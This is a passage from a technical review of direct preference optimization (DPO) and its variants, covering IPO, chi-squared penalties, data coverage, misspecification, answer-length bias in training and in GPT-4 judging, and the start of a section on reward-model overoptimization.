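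Rewards enter the optimal policy as exp(r/β), and an infinite reward gap is still infinite after dividing by β, so the losing answer gets probability zero. Raising β from 0.1 to 100 to keep the model near its starting point does not change this optimum.

Preference data can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three judges have about an even chance of all choosing it, and a single judge always produces a 100% preference one way or the other. Zephyr's training set had one verdict per pair, so every preference in it was deterministic in this sense. Azar and colleagues expected overfitting to be a particular risk for language models, which have a vast number of possible prompts and answers.

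Classical RLHF fits its reward model to the same pairs with the same kind of loss, so its ideal rewards are infinite too. According to Azar and colleagues, the reward model never reaches that ideal because developers regularise it and it underfits the data. The rewards therefore stay finite, and reinforcement learning balances them against the KL penalty, an accidental protection that DPO lacks.

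This is the least secure step of the argument because it rests on an observation about common practice, not a proof or measurement. A DPO run also stops after a finite number of updates, and Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the overfitting, so the two methods may differ less in practice than their optima do.

### Identity Preference Optimization

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that a logistic loss such as DPO's is lowest when the predicted log-odds equal the true ones. In DPO the predicted log-odds are β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so the optimal gap for a single pair is log(p/(1 − p))/β, where p is the true probability that the first answer is preferred to the second. For a 90% preference at β = 0.1, this gap is about 22, so the ratio of the two answers'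 probabilities changes by a factor of more than three billion.

Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. Since Ψ(p) = p cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty always has a finite quantity to work against. Writing h for the gap between the two log-ratios, the loss on a preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

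At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which corresponds to a change in the probability ratio by a factor of about 150. If the gap grows beyond 5, the loss rises and training reduces the gap, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Where judges disagree, some pairs move the gap towards 5 and others towards −5, so it settles in between. The table gives the optimal gaps when only two answers are possible.

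| Judges who prefer the first answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 22 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5 | 0.5 |

IPO settings are hard to compare across papers because authors scale the loss differently. The published version of the DeepMind paper multiplies it by β, while *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) and Kruzhilov's *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) omit that factor. The target stays the same, but at β = 0.1 the extra factor makes every gradient ten times smaller, so the same learning rate can produce quite different training runs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse quantity, so its target is β/2 and a larger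 β allows more drift.

Azar and colleagues illustrated their argument with bandit problems, in which the policy chooses from a short fixed list of answers and there is no prompt. When there are two answers, the reference model picks each half the time, and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 100% at any β. IPO's optimum gives it 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

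They then trained policies on three answers, a, b and c, with one comparison for each pair. Answer a beat both of the others, and b beat c. After 18,000 steps, the DPO policy had put all its probability on a at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference model when β was large. They repeated each run ten times with almost identical results.

In another test, one answer, c, never won a comparison, and DPO drove its probability to zero at every β. Azar and colleagues consider this case much more common in real data. In a dataset with one comparison per prompt, half of all answers never win. The published list of the test's data is probably misprinted, though, because it compares only a with b, once each way, and DPO's loss on those pairs has no gradient for c.

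These experiments confirm the algebra under the conditions it assumes. Every answer has its own parameter, so the policy can reach the optimum, and the largest problem has four answers. The paper goes too far in calling the experiments "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, and it leaves language models to future work.

### Thin data coverage and the chi-squared penalty

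IPO also has a limitation, described in an appendix to the DeepMind paper. The proof that its loss has a single best policy assumes that the data can contain every answer the reference model might give. If there are three possible answers and the data compare only two, the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the third, so infinitely many policies minimise it. Preference datasets with two answers per prompt have the same problem.

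Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which first appeared in July 2024, made missing answers their main subject. Their objection to the KL penalty holds even when the labels are noisy and no preference is certain. They assume that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model, and they measure how well such data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient:

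$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If a policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference model gives that answer one time in a thousand, the coefficient is 1,000 and the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. Few pairs in the dataset carry any information about the answer. If the reference model gives it one time in a million, the coefficient is a million and the data on it are a thousand times scarcer, but the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8. At β = 0.1, overestimating this rarer answer's reward by 1.4 is enough to outweigh the KL penalty for always giving it.

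The coverage coefficient equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Penalising this divergence makes the policy pessimistic, meaning that it avoids answers whose high estimated reward rests on little data. Huang and colleagues build this penalty into a method called χPO, which replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips extreme values. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, which breaks the formula that converts a policy into a reward.

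If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11, respectively.

Huang and colleagues show the consequence with a small example that has four answers, two of them rare, and two candidate reward functions that differ only in which rare answer is the good one. With ten preference pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The pairs then provide no evidence for one candidate over the other, and training may settle on the wrong one. The table gives the results for β = 0.1, calculated from their formulas.

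| Answer | True reward | Wrong estimate | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fairly good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.30. DPO lowers it to 0.03 and χPO raises it to 0.36, although both use the same wrong estimate. DPO also makes both answers that appeared in the data less probable. A larger β would protect DPO from the rare bad answer, but would also keep the policy too close to a reference model that gives a bad answer almost half the time. In a more elaborate example, DPO provably fails for every β.

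Their main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π*. Writing J for average true reward and n for the number of pairs, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

V limits the differences between implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The important term is C^{π*}, which measures the coverage of only the comparison policy. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding bound for DPO contains the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy the model can represent, and that coefficient may be very large.

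The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that rewards have a finite range, and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. The developer must also choose β to suit C^{π*}, which nobody knows in advance; without that knowledge, the bound contains the square of C^{π*}. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee if preferences can take any form, including cyclic ones. Their guarantee therefore depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that Azar and colleagues had wanted to remove.

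Huang and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter language model Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05 and one epoch, a standard setting for DPO, χPO's win rate was 56.5% and DPO's was 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four epochs, χPO had fallen to 48.0% and DPO to 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO won 14.7% of comparisons after one epoch and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. Comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO somewhat, because the same β gives it a stronger penalty. At their best settings the two methods performed almost equally well, so χPO's benefit was mainly that it worked across a wider range of settings.

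### Later results on coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (June 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every policy to reach the best one, while reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy needs only partial coverage. This is one possible explanation for the cases where PPO does better. The paper also proposes a hybrid that keeps the contrastive loss for the preference pairs and controls the KL divergence with fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. However, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of simplified linear models in which PPO has the same weakness as DPO, so the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the assumptions of the analysis.

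A February 2025 result narrows the claim that the KL penalty is too weak. Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its reward alone, while *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses reward minus the KL penalty and proves that, on this measure, an algorithm named KL-PCB needs coverage of only a single policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports fast learning under the same kind of coverage for the forward KL, which swaps the two models in the divergence. Neither result shows that the KL penalty is enough for plain DPO, which has no pessimistic term. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes pessimism as provably beneficial under KL-regularised objectives too.

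χPO's guarantee has a practical gap as well. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that it assumes answers drawn from the reference model. That is untrue of UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. Their alternative, PEPO, splits the preference data into parts and trains a separate DPO-style model on each. It then gives an answer a high probability only if all the models do.

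The proof for PEPO does not require knowing where the answers came from, but it covers only the tabular case, in which every answer to every prompt has its own adjustable probability. Barla and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on UltraFeedback and compared each with its own starting point. The Llama model trained with PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and the Mistral model won 87.2%, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. They used each method's best epoch, so these figures show peak quality but not how well it holds up over long training. A guarantee for real language models trained on other models' answers remains an open problem.

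*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proves a bound for another pessimistic variant, which also corrects for length and bad labels. This bound also depends on how well the data cover a baseline policy.

### Failures that more data would not cure

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, clean Bradley–Terry data in which every answer appears. DPO's derivation assumes an unrestricted policy, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising one answer's probability changes others as well.

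Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. To fit these, DPO has to increase θ, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With β = 10, its probability falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97.

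The loss is small because β is large, and the proof covers only large β. Still, RLHF with the correct reward could not make this mistake, because it would evaluate each value of θ by the average reward of the policy's own answers. The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss function, and it beat DPO in the paper's tests on language models. It is much harder to say how often such a conflict occurs in a model with billions of parameters.

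Wills and colleagues studied preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a problem that a larger language model cannot fix. Suppose that 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The log-odds are about 1 for each pair, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts log-odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. If only 75% actually prefer A to C, no set of rewards fits all three figures, even though the majorities consistently rank A first and C last. Wills and colleagues call their measure of this mismatch triangle-curl, and prove that it limits how low DPO's loss can go. This supports the DeepMind group's doubts about the Bradley–Terry model, but the bounds assume finite log-odds, so they don't cover the unanimous preferences that were central to the 2023 warning.

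IPO has these difficulties too. Chen and colleagues show that it ranks answers by their average chance of beating the sampled competitors. An answer that beats every rival 51% of the time can therefore rank below one that loses to it narrowly and beats the rest easily. They prove that no fixed way of sampling answers prevents this for all preferences, although IPO keeps the right order when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If developers repeatedly sample new training answers from the latest model, IPO can also oscillate or collapse onto a few answers under some settings, and the same paper finds similar behaviour in DPO.

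### From the optimum to a training run

The 2023 warning applies at the minimum of DPO's loss, but a real run stops before reaching it. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends once its gradient falls below a threshold t, which leaves a gap of log(β/t − 1)/β. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the estimated threshold was about 0.0006. At β = 0.1, the formula then gives a gap of about 51, which is finite but ten times IPO's target. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold will vary with the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of the run.

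The same experiments show that β does affect a finite run, though not as developers usually expect. A smaller β allows more drift at the optimum but also shrinks every gradient. Among the four values tested, the model moved furthest from the reference at 0.002, less at 0.01, and hardly at all at the smallest, 0.0005.

A counterexample with three answers is enough to refute the claim that DPO always solves the RLHF problem, or that β always limits drift. But only training runs on real language models can show how common these failures are, because their frequency depends on things a preference dataset doesn't record, such as how many people would have agreed with each label. Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the best β from the data. Barla and colleagues' bound grows with the number of possible prompts and the square of the number of possible answers, so it provides no guarantee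 for ordinary text at any realistic dataset size.

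## Experiments on answer length

Answer length was the first side effect of DPO that researchers studied closely in real training runs. It was already a familiar problem in RLHF, where a detailed study of it had appeared in October 2023, a month before Tulu 2.

### Length and reward in classical RLHF

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of PPO's improvement comes from longer answers alone. They trained Llama 7B models on three preference datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human preference labels. Stack has technical questions, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers, one under a prompt designed to make it worse.

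To control for length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared the results with the SFT model's answers. Lengths in the table are in tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
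| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Answer length after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Answer length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Answer length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

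On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. The share was smaller on Stack, partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO began.

The judges' apparent preference for long answers can't fully explain the last two rows. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to learn to write more descriptively.

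They traced the problem to the reward models. Longer answers are preferred only slightly more often in the datasets, yet the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was between 0.55 and 0.72. Throughout training, the reward models gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when it was the wrong choice.

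Later reward models can be biased toward concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models score a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. DeBERTa, an older model, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. A newer model from the Allen Institute did so 56% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 81% when it was concise.

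The DPO row comes from a small test in an appendix. DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets, but less than PPO did. The revised paper cites work from November 2023 alongside this test, so the October version probably didn't include it.

### Length bias in GPT-4 as a judge

Most evidence about DPO's quality came from judgments by GPT-4, which is also biased toward longer answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer.

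*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias toward longer answers by changing only the instructions to the model under test. By then AlpacaEval used a version of GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the baseline that other models were compared with. The same GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

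Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For each model m, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on the benchmark's prompts. Because the baseline is fixed, its terms can be merged with the model's, which gives

$$P(m \text{ wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\Big(a_m + b_m\tanh\big(\Delta L/s\big) + c_m\,g_x\Big)$$

Here a_m is the model's general quality, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and g_x describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline. Tanh flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than each of the first hundred. After fitting, the length term is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all prompts.

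Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and b_m is 1. Its raw win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three sets of instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is encouraging but not conclusive, because it rests on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. The method also assumes that a fair comparison requires equal length, so it removes credit for extra length even when that length makes an answer more useful.

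The corrected leaderboard of March 2024 was less favourable to open models. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues found the largest falls among open models that had gone through RLHF, and considered this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias. The exploitation could have been unintentional, since many developers trained on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled.

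### How much DPO lengthened answers

In March 2024, Park and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of length exploitation in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Each model then answered 256 held-out prompts.

Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones. They averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues (5% longer) and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries (8% longer). The lengths of individual dialogue answers varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. But the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and some were far longer than almost anything the models had trained on. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

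In one of the published samples, a user planning to move couches and beds asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model begins "Well yes and no" and then digresses about buying a driver's manual on Amazon, the number of trips needed for two couches, and the amount of plastic packaging in the world.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref). They reasoned that any exploitation must come from this reward, since a trained DPO policy is the optimal policy for it. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but on the model's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward (a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68). Singhal and colleagues found a similar relationship in separate reward models, although the two groups measured it differently.

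On this account, DPO learns a slight preference for length from the data and extends it to answers longer than any in the training data, where no training pair contradicts it. Classical RLHF fails in a similar way, but the failure is more surprising in DPO because DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training.

Part of the correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated, though. The reward is a sum over tokens, and a model writing its own answer tends to choose tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the reference model does. The average amount each token adds is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to grow with length even if the model has no bias toward long answers. The model didn't write the dataset's answers, so this doesn't apply to them. The contrast between the two sets of answers is real, but it is weaker evidence about the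 cause than it first appears.

### The early peak in win rate

The original DPO paper did not explain why dialogue win rates peaked early in training. To study this, Park and colleagues repeated the run for two epochs with β at 0.1, testing the model during training. Within the first tenth of an epoch, its answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, only answer length and KL divergence kept rising.

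Their explanation is that the model quickly learns length, the easiest feature to learn, and GPT-4 immediately rates longer answers higher. Further training makes answers even longer but teaches the model little about what makes them good.

A second run, with a penalty on length, supports this. Its answers grew only slightly longer, and its win rate improved steadily. After two epochs it had a higher win rate than the ordinary run, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Since the judge favours long answers, the higher win rate is hard to attribute to judge bias. But the comparison covers only one pair of runs, and no people judged the answers.

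### A penalty on length

The penalty starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts α for every token in the answer, where |y| is the answer's length:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The derivation then runs as it did for DPO, with r − α|y| in place of r. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − α|y|)/β), and solving for the reward gives

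$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

In the difference between two rewards, β log Z(x) cancels as before, but the length terms remain. Writing h for the gap between the two log-ratios, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

A longer preferred answer increases the margin. This sign is correct because length already explains part of the preference, which leaves less for the policy to learn.

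Before training, h is zero, so with α = 0.01 and a preferred answer 20 tokens longer than the other, the margin is 0.2 instead of 0. The weight on the pair's gradient is σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.50 under ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer were 20 tokens shorter, the weight would be 0.55.

The effect on the optimum is larger. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the longer answer (log-odds of about 0.41). With β at 0.1, the optimal log-ratio gap under ordinary DPO is 4.1. With the penalty, length accounts for 0.2 of the log-odds, and the optimal gap falls to 2.1.

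At the same β, the penalty shortened answers considerably and changed win rates by less than the margin of error, slightly up for dialogue and slightly down for summaries. The gains were larger between models with equal answer length. Penalised models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β at 0.5, and had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

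The penalty accounts for only part of these gains. The unpenalised models in that comparison kept their answers short by staying close to the reference model, which left them less room to improve in any respect. The penalised models drifted further from it, as measured by KL divergence. A developer can therefore allow more drift without making answers longer, which is a useful result but a narrower one than a 20% improvement over DPO.

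Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model size and two fairly small datasets. GPT-4 was the only judge, and with 256 prompts, each win rate has a 90% margin of error of about five points. The paper also gives inconsistent values of α for summaries, 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another. At 0.5, a 20-token difference would add 10 to the margin and leave almost nothing to learn from the pair, so the smaller values are probably correct.

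A small extra test suggests that answer length doesn't always double. When Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, was trained on UltraFeedback, its MT-Bench answers grew from 252 tokens to 276 with ordinary DPO and to 269 with the penalty. It scored 6.48 with ordinary DPO and 6.50 with the penalty.

### Is the loss itself sensitive to length?

Two later papers attribute the length bias to the DPO loss as well as the data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, June 2024) starts from the fact that DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 compared with the reference model. A 200-token answer gains 2 and a 100-token answer gains 1. This lowers the loss if the longer answer is preferred and raises it if the shorter one is,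 even though the model has learned nothing about content.

Lu and colleagues conclude that pairs with a longer preferred answer dominate the updates. This doesn't quite follow, because a wider gap in implicit reward between the two answers also reduces the weight on the pair's gradient. Longer answers still contribute more tokens to each update.

The SamPO paper describes training the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT model with DPO on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. With the second set, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 37 to 6. Training on the same pairs with SamPO, the paper's modified loss, gave a score of 34. SamPO draws an equal number of tokens at random from each answer before adding up the log-ratios. Since the pairs were identical, the way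 the DPO loss counts tokens must have caused most of the drop. Real datasets mix both kinds of pair, and on all of UltraFeedback the two methods' average benchmark scores differed by less than a point.

The SamPO paper also reports human judgments, which are rare in this literature. Thirty annotators marked answers from versions of a model based on Qwen1.5-72B as acceptable or not. On average, 70% of the SFT model's answers were acceptable, compared with 72% of the DPO model's and 78% of the SamPO model's. These figures show a gain in quality in a much larger model than Park and colleagues tested, but they don't show how much of the gain came from controlling length.

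Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offered a more formal argument in September, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers, and find that the two derivatives are in the ratio π_θ(y_l)/π_θ(y_w). A longer answer nearly always has a lower probability, so the loss is more sensitive to it. They argue that training therefore makes the longer answer more likely when it is preferred, but when it is dispreferred, training makes it less likely without necessarily making the shorter one more likely, so the model drifts towards longer answers overall.

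The derivative is correct, but it doesn't describe what the optimiser does. Training changes the model's parameters, and a change in parameters moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which cancels the larger derivative. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers therefore have exactly equal weight in the DPO gradient, whatever the answers' lengths. Only the argument's point about adding up tokens still holds.

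The proposed remedy, LD-DPO, discounts every token of the longer answer beyond the length of the shorter one. If the answers have 100 and 150 tokens, a discount factor of 0.5 makes the last 50 tokens of the longer answer count half. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a factor of 0 ignores the extra tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six starting models, all trained on UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

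| Starting model | Before | DPO | DPO with Park's penalty | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220, 6.6% | 266, 6.7% | 198, 7.6% | 208, 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452, 23.5% | 487, 25.5% | 461, 26.3% | 449, 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167, 8.4% | 235, 12.6% | 155, 12.2% | 144, 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326, 38.3% | 393, 40.2% | 318, 41.1% | 308, 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173, 7.6% | 204, 10.2% | 168, 8.8% | 155, 12.1% |
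| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373, 34.1% | 437, 35.6% | 365, 38.9% | 356, 40.9% |

DPO lengthened answers in every row, by 8 to 41%, much less than the doubling in the Pythia experiments. LD-DPO had the best win rate in every row and made answers shorter than they had been before preference training. The comparison somewhat favors LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten discount factors for it but list only one setting for Park's penalty.

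One of their results fits poorly with their theory. With the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, they discounted the extra tokens only in preferred answers, then only in dispreferred ones. The first change shortened answers by 41 tokens and the second by 42. If a pull towards long preferred answers were the main cause of the extra length, the first change should have shortened answers more.

Results for the same model show how fragile these measurements are. Lu and colleagues also trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO, and its answers went from 421 tokens to 422. Liu and colleagues measured a rise of about a fifth, from 326 to 393. Their test set-ups must have differed, because their figures for the model before DPO are almost 100 tokens apart.

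### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran a more careful test in *BA-DPO*, with human labels and three runs of each method. They used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens (33%) and the larger model's by 68 tokens (22%).

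In their data, annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, with each winning around 73% of the time against an answer without the feature. After DPO, length rose sharply, while the share of answers with Markdown hardly changed. Both should have increased if DPO only copied the biases in its labels, so the result supports the view that the loss adds a length-specific effect. But SamPO, which is meant to remove that effect, left the 8B model's answers as long as DPO's and made the smaller model's 36 tokens longer.

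The labels clearly affect answer length too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs in which the larger model's answer always counted as better. The GPT-4o labels led to answers about 200 characters longer. DPO can also shorten answers if the preferred answers in the data tend to be shorter. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), where many of the dispreferred answers were long explanations, ordinary DPO cut the average reply to multiple-choice questions from 28 words to 15.

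Results for Park's penalty outside the original paper are mixed:

- Ferrara and colleagues found that it removed 77 to 89% of the added length, but the model's implicit reward then favoured shorter answers more than the annotators did. At the published strength of 0.02, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens and its use of Markdown rose.
- In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised the length-controlled win rate in four of the six settings and lowered the MT-Bench score in five.
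- Lu and colleagues measured a fall from 372 to 250 tokens with the Tulu 2 model, but only from 250 to 246 with Pythia on Anthropic's dialogues, one of the cases where Park and colleagues had seen a large effect.
- *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied it to several rounds of DPO in a row and saw a reduction of only 6%.

Much of this variation probably comes from α, since a fixed penalty per token has to suit the dataset. Ferrara and colleagues replace it with a number learned during training, which estimates how strongly the annotators favour the longer answer. Their method removed about half of the added length without reversing the preference. *AdaDPO* (2026) changes the loss differently, by balancing the gradients of the two answers. It gave shorter answers than DPO in 12 of 16 combinations of settings, and a higher length-controlled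 win rate in 13.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that, with every method of this kind, one cannot tell from preference labels whether longer answers are better or whether all the annotators share a bias towards them, because both would produce the same choices. The developer has to decide how much length to allow. Using an AI judge doesn't solve this problem either. In their 8B experiments, the judge's scores tracked answer length almost exactly, so they couldn't tell whether their shorter answers had lost any quality.

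*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute, describes preference data in which the preferred answer was often the longer one. Controlling for length during DPO made the models' answers much shorter and lowered their benchmark scores at that stage, but the length-controlled version was the better model after subsequent reinforcement learning.

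## Experiments on overoptimization

Longer answers explain only part of why DPO's win rates peak so early. In Park and colleagues' runs, the policy kept drifting from the reference model long after its win rate had stopped rising. Rafailov and colleagues had asked in the original DPO paper whether a similar dip in their own results was overoptimization. The term came from classical RLHF, where researchers at OpenAI had measured the effect seven months before the DPO paper came out.

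### The curve in classical RLHF

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy to score well on a proxy and tracked its gold score, which was not used to train the policy.

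The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For policies trained with PPO, this formula fitted the gold score R well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}\big]}$$

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, where the score is zero by definition. The constants α and β are fitted to the measured curve. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO's loss, which the developer chooses.

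The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The curve returns to zero at e times that distance, where the policy is no better than when it started. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20, and the gain is gone by a KL divergence of 148. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

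Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of proxy, so a larger proxy differed only in having a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and further out. Using a larger policy hardly moved the peak. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. It worked much like stopping training sooner, although they warn that this result could depend on their settings.

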